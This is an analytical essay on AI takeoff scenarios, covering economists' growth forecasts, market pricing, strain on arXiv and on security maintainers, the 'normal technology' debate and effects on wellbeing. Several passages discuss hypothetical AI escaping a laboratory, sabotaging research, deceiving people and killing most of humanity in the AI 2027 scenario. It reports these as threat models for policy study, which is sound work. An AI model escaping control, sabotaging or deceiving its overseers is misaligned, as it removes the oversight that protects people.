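In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 and matches their cost and reliability. AI researchers finish years of work in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Growth before 2030 would show little of this technology's effect because it would barely have arrived. In the last column, which covers a period fifteen years or more after AI could do most work, the median economist still expected the economy to take about 20 years to double, while Christiano's "slow" takeoff requires it to double in four.

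Economists gave several reasons, including past technologies, slow adoption, an ageing population and shortages of infrastructure. They were also unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7% for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress. Some AI specialists forecast more than 10%. The median expert thought the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from 62% to 55% by 2050 under rapid progress, with AI causing about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

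The economists gave these answers between October 2025 and February 2026, before AI solved a string of famous mathematical problems, and they put the chance of rapid progress at only 14%. But raising that chance wouldn't change their overall forecast much. If an economist who expected 3.3% growth under rapid progress and 2.5% overall raised the chance from 14% to 60%, the overall forecast would rise by less than half a percentage point.

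Only about 3% of the experts contacted completed the survey, and the researchers classed only two of the 69 economists as well known. The participants may also have found the rapid scenario hard to imagine and so forecast growth close to familiar rates. There is no historical precedent to check their forecasts against, because no economy has had machines that could do most human work.

### How would financial markets price a takeoff?

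Investors have money at stake, so their expectations might be a better guide than a survey. If people expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes interest rates up. Economists often write this as r = ρ + γg, where r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how impatient people are, g is expected consumption growth, and γ is how quickly extra spending becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, growth of 2% gives a real rate of 3%. At the 19% growth a slow takeoff requires, the rate would be 20%.

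Fear of extinction would also raise real interest rates, because people wouldn't save for a future they didn't expect to see. A 2% chance of extinction each year would add about two percentage points. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow used this reasoning in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH is the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices reflect what investors know. They found that real rates had tended to be higher when people expected faster growth. Because long-term real rates were low at the time, the three concluded that markets were not pricing in transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within 30 years.

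In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi measured US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. They found that long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In a simple model, this means that investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, such as extinction or vast abundance, had become less likely. Someone who expected each release to bring a takeoff closer would not predict either change. But there were only a few major releases, and a lot of other news can move bonds over several weeks.

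A rise in rates would be just as hard to interpret. In the formula above, a one-in-ten chance of 19% growth raises the real rate by only about one and a half percentage points. Real yields on ten-year American bonds rose by more than three percentage points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the central bank was fighting inflation. Government borrowing and borrowing to build data centres also raise rates. Greater uncertainty about jobs can lower them, because worried people save more.

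Share prices don't solve the problem, because faster growth raises profits but also raises interest rates, which makes future profits worth less today. In the same simple model, a share in the whole economy is worth 1/(ρ + (γ − 1)g) times its yearly dividend. When γ is 1, growth has no effect on that multiple. When γ is 2, doubling growth from 2% to 4% lowers it from 33 to 20. Shares in particular companies are more informative, since investors can bet on chip-makers and against firms that AI might replace, as many did after Citrini's memo. But a chip-maker can also be very valuable without a takeoff if a billion people use chatbots.

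Interest rates are hard to read as evidence about institutional lag, mainly because they depend on growth in consumption, which comes only when people put AI to work. Investors who thought AI would be superhuman by 2028 but take twenty years to reshape the economy would push rates up very little in the short run. Low rates might therefore mean that investors don't believe in a takeoff, or that they do but agree with the economists who expect slow adoption. Investors who expected disaster would also have trouble profiting from being right.

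### More papers for the same readers

Scientists depend on other scientists to check their work, and AI has made papers much easier to write than to check. Researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science post papers on the site arXiv before formal review. Monthly submissions there roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. arXiv said in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". From 1 October it limited each person to two submissions a month.

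Submissions to arXiv rose to a then-record 42,152 in October despite its cap on submissions per author, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is usually busy, and one month is too little to judge the cap by. But a per-person limit can't hold down the total if more people submit or co-authors take turns submitting. arXiv called the cap a stopgap, and its moderators still have to do the same job with slightly more papers.

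STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its submission rules for 2027. Its organisers thought AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them, as they explain in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies*. Previously, an important result was good evidence that its authors understood the subject, and committees relied on that when choosing papers and hiring people. Under the new rules, each author may submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

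This is closer to rebuilding the factory, because the organisers changed what authors have to show. They did so between one yearly conference and the next, which is fast for any institution. The change did not reduce the workload. The previous two conferences received about 800 submissions each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November. Hiring may take longer to change, because no organiser can impose new rules on every university. In *How Will We Judge?* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a proposal from a group of professors that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's papers written since July 2026 and test how well the candidate understands them.

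### More flaws for the same maintainers

Software security has a similar bottleneck with more immediate risks. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice as many as in all of 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI and says attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of the flaws, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). But if that share stays the same while the total doubles, attackers exploit twice as many flaws.

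Finding a software flaw makes people safer only once someone repairs it and users install the repair. VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers may have repaired flaws that the ledger still listed as open, so the true share could be higher.

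A maintainer has to confirm that each flaw is real, write a repair and make sure it doesn't break anything else. AI can help with all of this, but somebody still has to accept responsibility for the change. Companies with large security teams can keep up better. *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (Krebs on Security, 2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any previous full year. Much of the free software that other programs rely on has only a few volunteers to do the same work.

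## Does slow adoption limit a takeoff or leave society exposed to it?

American workers use generative AI for about 6% of their working hours, while Anthropic appears to be improving its models about twice as fast as before. Some researchers find this gap reassuring, because AI can't transform hospitals and banks that hardly use it. Others think a takeoff could happen inside one company without involving hospitals or banks, and that they would then be unprepared for it.

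### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, is the best-known case that AI will affect society slowly. They call AI "normal" because they consider it comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed daily life enormously but gradually. They expect AI's economic and social effects to take decades, and they reject fast takeoff.

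The essay distinguishes between the invention of new AI methods, product development and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, making the next version of a language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is product development, and getting law firms to adopt the tool throughout their work is diffusion. A company can release a model to millions of people overnight, but lawyers still have to learn which of its mistakes to look for. Laws and organisations may also have to change, which can take far longer. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) points out that air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks.

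Adoption is slowest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods, partly because simple methods are easier to check. They also describe a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

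One argument is that slow adoption also limits invention. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after only hours of playing against itself. But self-driving cars took more than two decades because, for safety, each version could be deployed only a little more widely than the last. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss two causes of such delays: developers have to wait for failures they can learn from, and people may not want to be experimented on. Narayanan wrote in slides for a talk that AI has finished learning from the internet and now "needs to learn by doing".

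If this is right, people have time to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI causes benefits and harms when people deploy it, so regulators, employers and insurers get many chances to intervene. They think this would hold even if AI could improve itself, because many limits on its power lie outside the system. For example, a smarter AI would still need permission to test a drug on patients. They acknowledge in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

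Their guide also separates an economic claim from a safety claim. The economic claim is that better AI won't remove the obstacles to diffusion. The safety claim is that people can control AI without first giving it the right values. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. Slow adoption by American companies supports the economic claim, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI company can control a powerful model in its own laboratory.

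*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and restated the position. The paper sorts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. Many heads of AI companies, along with some of the industry's strongest critics, expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. Others treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues want to take both AI's power and the obstacles seriously.

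The emphasis has changed since 2025. The original essay said little about recursive self-improvement, but the new organisation plans to test regularly how close AI is to it. Kapoor and colleagues also want to reform slow institutions, not only rely on them for stability. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years. Sceptics often stop there, whereas Kapoor and colleagues ask how to make the trials faster.

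The obstacles that delay a cure can also delay a harmful product, so removing them would shorten the delay that the 2025 essay's argument relies on. Kapoor and colleagues want society to become better at withstanding and recovering from harm, and they call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. But if the reforms succeed before that resilience exists, society could be less protected than under the slow rules.

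### A takeoff that needs no customers

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, but the boldest ones set the pace of adoption. A hospital might spend months deciding whether to buy a sepsis predictor, while a doctor can just open ChatGPT. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. These figures are so far apart that they probably measure different things, and neither shows how often a chatbot changed a patient's treatment. But doctors clearly started using chatbots without waiting for hospitals to approve them, which the history of sepsis software gave no reason to expect.

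The disagreement about doctors matters less than the one about AI companies, because most of the important adoption in AI 2027 happens inside AI companies, the government and the armed forces. An AI company faces unusually few obstacles to using its own models. Its staff are experts, regulators have little say over its internal research, and it doesn't need to persuade customers to buy anything. Its researchers can start using a new model as soon as it works, so a takeoff could be well under way before slower adopters, such as law firms, have chosen which AI tools to use.

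A company may also have good reasons to keep its best model to itself. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that internal deployment lets companies automate research talent, their scarcest resource, and shelters them from rivals and outside oversight. It expects the most advanced systems to exist first, "and maybe exclusively", inside the companies that build them.

Safety testing often concentrates on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares the usual pre-release tests to crash tests for cars, which make sense because the main danger is to the customer. But an AI model could do serious damage before it has any customers, for instance if someone steals it or if it sabotages the research it is helping with.

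Slow diffusion could make such a takeoff harder to notice. Most people judge AI by the products they use and its effect on jobs. If both change slowly, voters and officials have little reason to suspect that anything unusual is happening inside a company. Even specialists depend on what the company will publish. As Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful.

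The argument is strong for research, since a company can use AI for programming and experiments without the rest of the economy adopting it. It is weaker about what happens next. AI Futures Project suggests that a company with superintelligence could use it to overcome other obstacles, for example by influencing officials to cut red tape. But the two sides disagree partly about whether any AI would have that much power over institutions. AI Futures Project accepts that factories and robots would face more barriers than office work, though it expects AI to overcome those too.

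### Which evidence would separate the two views?

Members of both camps published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in Asterisk in November 2025. They define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything the best people can, including learning unfamiliar work, but faster and more cheaply. All of them think AI will be a fairly normal technology until strong AGI exists. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree that the world would be far from normal if someone developed and deployed strong AGI within ten years.

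Narayanan and Kapoor think AGI can't be built in a laboratory alone because it would need long experience of the real world, which would limit the pace of development. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their position, asks "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" AI Futures Project replies that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. It argues that self-driving cars took decades because current AI needs far more examples than people do, and later AI may not. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a teenager has already spent years learning how the physical world works, but it does show that learning to drive doesn't have to take twenty years.

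Much of what people cite as evidence for one side is compatible with both. At a workshop in July 2025, some members of the two groups spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the near future and found none.

| Possible observation | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI 2027 team |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats experts on existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Possible | Possible |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | Not very surprising | Not very surprising |
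| The economy adopts AI gradually before strong AGI | Expected | Expected |
| AI automates all the tasks in AI research | People still limit the pace | Progress accelerates dramatically |
| AI starts an unfamiliar job | It needs long practice in the real world | It eventually learns as fast as the best people |
| AI competes with trained teams at forecasting elections | No meaningful advantage | Probably some advantage |

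The fourth row is the most useful for judging a takeoff. Commenting on a chart of how much of its own work Anthropic has automated, Narayanan predicts that even fully automating individual tasks won't cause a sudden jump, because people would still do the essential but hard-to-specify work between them. He points to software teams whose AI now writes nearly all their code. They deliver products only moderately faster, and it is unclear how much better off their users are.

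His prediction can be tested inside an AI company. As people do less of the research, progress should level off if he is right and keep accelerating if AI Futures Project is right. METR's finding that Anthropic has doubled its pace doesn't settle this, because people still direct the research there. Much stronger evidence for a takeoff would be agents succeeding at the kind of research they failed at in the CRUX experiment, which *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* also describes.

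In their joint statement, both camps expected that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. This was too cautious, because OpenAI had published an AI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem by September 2026. The solution shows how much AI can achieve without real-world trials, as the AI 2027 team would expect. But trials matter least in mathematics, so Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the result without changing their theory. They would find it harder to explain a laboratory-trained AI that quickly outperformed experienced managers in an unfamiliar business.

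### Why has so little changed?

In his July 2026 criticism of the AI 2040 scenario, Ngo calls the difference between AI's measured abilities and its effects a "great divergence". He thinks that someone shown today's benchmark scores ten or twenty years ago would have guessed that AIs held enormous political power, that there had been far-reaching scientific breakthroughs or that a large share of office jobs had disappeared. None of these had happened when he wrote, so anyone who predicts a takeoff should explain why the next decade will be different.

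Ngo considers several explanations. AI models may rely on memory more than people do, so a high score on a familiar kind of question exaggerates how well they would handle a new one. Obstacles in the economy may be holding back capable AI. He favors the explanation that clever workers don't automatically make progress together. Psychology has attracted many brilliant people over the past few decades, yet he thinks their work hasn't produced a much better understanding of the mind. A company with a million AI researchers could have the same problem.

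Kokotajlo replied that using AI to speed up AI research is a real-world impact, probably the most important kind, and that it was happening faster than almost anyone had expected. He added that AI companies' revenue and AI's contribution to economic growth had both exceeded the predictions in AI 2027. Another reader doubted that there was much of a divergence to explain. This reader thought that someone who looked at the length of the programming tasks AI could complete, instead of its exam results, would have guessed coding revenue about right.

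Events since July have strengthened Kokotajlo's reply. METR has estimated a large speed-up at Anthropic, and AI has produced important mathematical results, so at least one of the missing effects on Ngo's list has begun to appear. The divergence is still a good reason not to infer mass unemployment from a benchmark, but it is weak evidence of slow progress inside AI companies, because outsiders are least able to see the impact most relevant to a takeoff.

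However, Ngo's comparison with psychology does apply inside AI companies. Narayanan raises a similar worry about what he calls the "production-progress paradox," in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures. AI could make this worse if everyone consults similar models and ends up with similar ideas. METR's estimate is some evidence that Anthropic has avoided the problem so far, but mainly for well-specified tasks.

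### When the slowest step sets the pace

Eth and Davidson's limit on partly automated research also applies to the wider economy. Economists such as Chad Jones use "weak link" models, in which the slowest essential step holds back the whole process. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI can do 90 hours of the work. If AI does its part ten times faster, the project takes 19 hours, 9 of AI work and 10 of human work, which is about five times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times faster, the total falls to 10.9 hours, or about nine times as fast. Even if AI worked instantly, the 10 human hours would remain, so a project that is 90% automated can be at most ten times as fast.

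Under the model, a huge improvement in AI could have a small effect on the economy. Suppose a new medicine takes four years to discover and eight years to test. If AI cuts discovery to one day, patients get the medicine after about eight years instead of twelve, only 1.5 times as fast. A benchmark of drug discovery would show a much larger improvement than patients would experience.

Because the limit rises steeply as AI takes over the last human tasks, a long period of modest effects can end suddenly. The model can't predict when that will happen, and people looking at economic statistics before then might conclude that nothing dramatic is coming.

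The reason a slow step stays in place matters as much as how long it takes. A hospital can't choose to skip clinical trials, because the law requires them, but an AI company that makes a researcher approve every experiment could drop that rule tomorrow if a rival were catching up. Narayanan values this human bottleneck because it keeps people in control, and he thinks that control could break down if self-improvement became fully closed-loop. He therefore considers closed-loop self-improvement a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a company uses. Weak-link models show that human approval would slow a takeoff, but not that companies would keep requiring it.

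Slow steps can also favour attackers. If AI makes finding software flaws a hundred times faster for both sides, a criminal can use a new flaw at once, while defenders still have to wait for a fix.

### If only one side gets better AI

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that the AI 2027 scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. In the scenario, cures for cancer and ageing arrive by 2029, yet in the race ending the AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030 with diseases that spread unnoticed.

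Buterin lists defences that people are already developing. He suggests that cleaner air could cut the spread of a disease by a factor of 4, instant warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, which multiply to an 18-fold reduction. In a population without immunity, a person with measles infects roughly 12 to 18 others, so this would bring the number down to one or fewer and outbreaks would die out. But Buterin gives a range of 10- to 20-fold, and at the lower end each case would still infect more than one other person.

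Buterin thinks these defences don't have to be perfect, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail could deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. They do depend on the attacking AI not controlling local security forces, not being able to hack everyone's defences at once, and not controlling information so completely that nobody tries to resist. He is optimistic about software security because developers with powerful AI could find a program's flaws before releasing it. To protect people from manipulation, he wants them to have their own AI that is loyal to them and checks what they read. He thinks it might be enough for politicians, officials and some company staff to have one.

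Buterin's objection identifies a real inconsistency in the scenario. If the strongest AI can cover the land with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put air filters and sensors in buildings. But adoption could still be slow, because somebody has to pay for the installation, landlords have to agree and inspectors have to approve the work, while the attacking AI controls its own factories. Buterin admits that some of his defences may be unrealistic on a short timeline, and says his arguments become stronger the more time people have.

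The second-strongest AI might also be far weaker than the strongest. At Agent-4's multiplier of 50, OpenBrain makes more than eight years of algorithmic progress in two months, so a rival only two months behind could be unable to defend anyone. Buterin himself concludes that defence is unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. He wants AI to spread widely enough to maintain a balance of power, although he also supports slowing superintelligence.

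Narayanan and Kapoor think slow diffusion provides time to respond, but Buterin thinks it can itself be the danger. Both can be right about different uses of AI. It is safer for a hospital to delay adopting an untested diagnostic tool than to delay repairing its computers.

### Which harms does slow adoption prevent?

Slow adoption protects society most when the harm depends on many organisations using AI. The crash in Citrini's scenario can't begin until companies replace large numbers of employees, and a faulty diagnostic tool can't injure patients in hospitals that haven't bought it. If ten hospitals try the tool first, the others can learn from their mistakes.

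Slow adoption offers little protection when one company or a few attackers can cause the harm alone. The table shows whether this is true of each of the main dangers in the scenarios.

| Harm | Who has to adopt AI first? | Effect of slow adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Mass unemployment or a fall in consumer spending | Many employers | Delays the harm and allows time to adjust |
| Injuries from unreliable AI in medicine or transport | Hospitals, carmakers and their customers | Limits the harm while people find the faults |
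| Public services that can't do without one supplier | Many governments | Keeps alternatives available |
| A foreign state steals an unreleased model | The company that built it | Little or none |
| A model escapes or sabotages research | The company that built it | Little or none |
| A few people control far more powerful AI than anyone else | Their own company or government | Can widen their lead |
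| Attacks on computers or with engineered diseases | The attackers | Makes harm worse if defenders are slower |

An AI that escaped from a laboratory might still need factories, money or human helpers before it could threaten a whole country, and slow, varied institutions could make those harder to get. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies most directly to a takeoff in this case. How much protection the institutions would give depends on how well the AI could deceive people or break into their systems, which adoption figures don't measure.

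The time that slow adoption provides is also useful only to people who know they need it. Suppose a company's research took off in January and ordinary businesses would not feel the effects for five years. A government that learned of it in February would have almost five years to prepare for the economic effects, but one that learned of it from the unemployment figures would have almost none. In the Asterisk statement, both camps agreed that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous and potentially catastrophic, though they disagreed about whether it was likely.

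## Do the scenarios leave out human wellbeing and social life?

A government that learned of a takeoff early would still have to decide what to protect. AI 2027 covers computing power and China at length but has little on people's health, friendships or satisfaction with their lives. AI 2040 covers jobs and incomes in more detail, though even its lead forecaster finds the social effects hard to predict.

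### What AI 2027 covers

AI 2027 opens each chapter with a small chart of the state of the world and gives many more figures in the text, but the coverage is very uneven.

| Subject | What AI 2027 contains |
|---|---|
| AI research | A progress multiplier at each stage |
| Computing power | OpenBrain's share of the world total |
| Companies and markets | Company values and share prices |
| Public opinion | Approval of OpenBrain, and how many Americans call AI the top problem |
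| Jobs | Hiring of programmers, remote jobs done by AI, unemployment |
| Inequality | It soars in the hopeful ending, though a basic income leaves everyone with enough |
| Relationships | One American in ten considers an AI a close friend |
| Health | Cures for many diseases, but no figures for how long or how well people live |
| Life satisfaction and trust between people | No figures |
| Countries other than America and China | They mostly react to events |

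Even the passages about jobs are mostly about money. In late 2026, junior programmers struggle to find work while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a fortune, but readers don't learn how else either group's lives change.

The scenarios therefore do mostly leave out human wellbeing and social life, but AI 2027's best-known critics have focused on other faults. Future Scouting's *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* summarises Marcus's and titotal's objections about missing probabilities and a fragile model. Other scenarios often have the same omission. Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from September 2026, includes an extreme case in which GDP is 32% higher by 2030, but its main outcomes are output, wages, unemployment, workers' share of income and moves between occupations.

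Some writers have started from people's lives instead, without responding to either scenario. Imagining the Digital Future's *Being Human in 2035* (2025) asked technology experts how AI would affect the experience of being human. About 300 replied, and most expected "deep and meaningful" or "dramatic" change within a decade. That answer covers how large the change would be but not whether it would be good. In the story *Slopworld 2035*, people put too much trust in AI that is less intelligent than they are, which leads to stagnation and inequality. Its author doesn't expect it to come true.

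### AI 2040's jobs and incomes

In AI 2040, most people lose their jobs even though, from the mid-2030s, an international deal holds AI at about the level of top human experts. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Kokotajlo discusses the years 2036 and 2037, when only 8% of Americans still have paid work. By comparison, the median expert in Karger and colleagues' survey thought 55% of adults would still be working or looking for work in 2050, even after rapid AI progress.

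The government replaces the lost wages with a "citizen's dividend". According to Astral Codex Ten, it starts at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for extreme deflation.

That is a 64-fold rise in two years. In the same scenario, countries cap their economic growth at a doubling each year, which would allow only a fourfold rise over that time. America has roughly 340 million people, so the 2035 dividend would cost about $540 trillion, or some 18 times the country's present yearly output. The dividend could take a growing share of the economy, but much of the increase probably comes from the adjustment for falling prices. The figure reasonably expresses how cheap robot-made goods have become, but it is a poor guide to whether someone could afford things that robots can't make more of, such as a house near their parents.

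Economists and AI researchers have mainly disputed the growth that these incomes depend on. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* reports that Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that AI would spread so quickly, that the economy would grow 50% in 2032, or that selling data centre permits alone could pay for a larger welfare state. If he is right, people might lose their jobs before the money to support them exists.

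Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that life in this scenario would be "pretty great for people materially". He was much less sure about the social side, where he expected massive disruption, some of it good. Political factions would break up and re-form around new issues, and old ideologies would give way to new ones, many of them discovered by AIs. When Rodriguez asked whether people could keep up, Kokotajlo said social change would be slower than the growth figures suggest, because people would still think at their usual speed. But it would be faster than anyone is used to, because people would be talking to AI assistants that think a hundred times faster.

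New Work New Culture, a project based on the ideas of philosopher Frithjof Bergmann, makes the most direct criticism of AI 2040 on wellbeing. It praises the scenario for treating safety, ownership and distribution as one problem, but argues that a dividend protects people from need, not from meaninglessness. Someone with money and free time may still have no workshop, no place to learn and no say in the systems that run everyday life. The project calls this a "golden cage" and wants societies to give people places and tools to use their freedom, and ways to challenge decisions made by machines.

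The point about having a say is stronger than the one about meaning, because Kokotajlo's team never claims that a dividend would give anyone a purpose. AI 2040 includes some protection, since several companies offer similar AIs and publish their research. But people outside America and China have little influence. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes their governments as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" that get a share of the wealth in return for following the rules.

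### Health and wealth without happiness

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a three-year project that collects forecasts from computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers and economists (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). It compares these with forecasts from superforecasters and the public. Its tenth survey ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives the results.

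The survey's measure of life satisfaction was a question that Gallup asks around the world. People imagine a ladder on which 10 is the best possible life for them and 0 is the worst, and choose the step they are on. The panel had to forecast the global average.

| Outcome | Recent level | If AI progress is slow | If AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 | 2.5 million (2023) | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
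| US life expectancy in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |
| Global life satisfaction in 2040 | 5.44 (2025) | About 5.5–5.6 | About 5.5–5.6 |

The first two rows give the median expert's forecasts. The last row gives the range for most groups of forecasters, and no group's median was above 6.1 in any scenario. Under rapid progress, the median expert also expected advanced economies to grow 5% a year in 2050, more than twice their recent rate, and developing economies to grow close to 6%, about their rate in the 2000s. Some panel members feared that AI and robots would bring manufacturing back to rich countries and close the usual route out of poverty.

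Many forecasters expected life satisfaction to stay flat because it always has. The 2008 financial crisis, the Covid pandemic and recent inflation hardly moved the global average. Others thought the new wealth would not reach most people, or that AI would cause a "crisis in human purpose".

But a steady average is weak evidence that a technology makes no difference to people. In experiments in 2019, people wanted about $17,530 to give up search engines for a year, yet average ladder scores have barely moved in over a decade. The panel thought American chatbot users would, on average, want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and $1,500 by 2030 if progress is rapid, although a few heavy users pull up the average. Either people value these tools much more than the tools improve their lives, or the ladder misses much of the benefit.

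At least one of the panel's earlier forecasts about AI now looks too cautious. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. This matters less for the forecasts in the table, because the panel was told to assume rapid progress. But people who found such progress unlikely may not have imagined its effects very vividly.

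The wording of a question can also greatly change the answer. Bouchard points to a 2023 survey by the same institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million. The life satisfaction question is probably less affected by wording because it has a familiar scale and a long record, but that record may keep everyone's answers close to 5.44.

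### What income doesn't replace

Economists have better evidence on money and happiness than on AI and happiness. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson finds that life satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income. Doubling an income of $10,000 therefore adds about as much satisfaction as doubling one of $100,000, though the second takes ten times as much money. She finds no clear point at which extra income stops raising life satisfaction.

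This makes the LEAP forecast look pessimistic. Suppose that doubling income adds half a point on the ladder, which is roughly the gap between one country and another with twice its income. If incomes worldwide grew 3% a year from 2025 to 2040, they would rise by 56%, enough to add about 0.3 points. That is two to five times the increase most of the panel expected, so the forecasters must think that something else will cancel the benefit or that income affects the score less over time than it does between countries.

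America is an example of both problems. The share of Americans who call themselves "very happy" has fallen since the early 1990s, while the country has become richer. Stevenson thinks this is partly because the gains went disproportionately to people who were already rich. Loneliness may also have contributed. Americans spent an average of 60 minutes a day with friends in 2003 and 20 minutes in 2020, and most of the drop came before the pandemic.

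Income does even less for people's sense of purpose. In Gallup data from 132 countries, people in poor countries were more likely to feel that their lives have an important purpose. The difference disappears once researchers account for religion, so wealth itself may not be the cause. In a Japanese government survey, richer people reported slightly more purpose, but volunteering and taking part in the community mattered much more.

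Stevenson also compares AI to household appliances. Washing machines and vacuum cleaners freed little of women's time at first, because people began to expect cleaner houses and more elaborate meals. In 1965, American mothers still did 32 hours of housework a week, more than mothers and fathers combined do today. The benefit came later, when many women took paid jobs. She expects AI to raise standards for office work in the same way before it frees anyone's time. The comparison is less comforting for a full takeoff, because those women moved into work that machines couldn't do.

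Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*, argues that governments could replace the income from a lost job much more easily than the happiness and meaning it provided. Losing a job raises a person's risk of death, which suggests that work is more than an unpleasant way to earn money. She cites the philosopher John Danaher, who worries that people would lose the sense of achievement that comes from seeing their own efforts change something. But she thinks AI is unlikely to automate most jobs in the medium term, because physical work is expensive to automate. More workers might move from offices to physical jobs, usually after long unemployment and with a pay cut.

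Income forecasts can miss some of the harm from unemployment. In *The Origins of Happiness* (2018), Andrew Clark and colleagues estimate that unemployment lowers life satisfaction by about 0.7 points out of 10, apart from the effect of lost income. Suppose AI eliminates 10 million American jobs, about what the median expert in Karger and colleagues' survey expected by 2050 under rapid progress, and the government replaces every lost salary in full. These workers' incomes would not fall, but by that estimate, life satisfaction among those who stayed unemployed would still be about 0.7 points lower on average.

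| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Income of the people who lost their jobs | None |
| Their life satisfaction | Down 0.7 points each |
| Total loss | 7 million points |
| Average life satisfaction of 270 million adults | Down less than 0.03 points |

Economic statistics would show that the policy had worked perfectly, and even a national survey of life satisfaction would hardly register the harm. Someone who had earned $60,000 a year would need about $158,000 to make up for the 0.7 points with money alone if each doubling of income adds half a point, or about $680,000 if it adds only 0.2 points.

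This calculation shouldn't be extended to AI 2040's America, where more than nine in ten people have no job. Unemployment probably hurts partly because most other people are working. Retired people don't have jobs either, and Stevenson notes that low-income workers report a greater sense of purpose after they retire. A jobless society could feel more like unemployment or more like retirement, depending on what people expected of each other.

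### When institutions no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that institutions serve people partly because they need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI did the work and fought the wars, and its owners paid the taxes, a strike or a mutiny would no longer threaten anyone in power. The harm the paper describes doesn't require a fast takeoff or an AI that plots against anyone.

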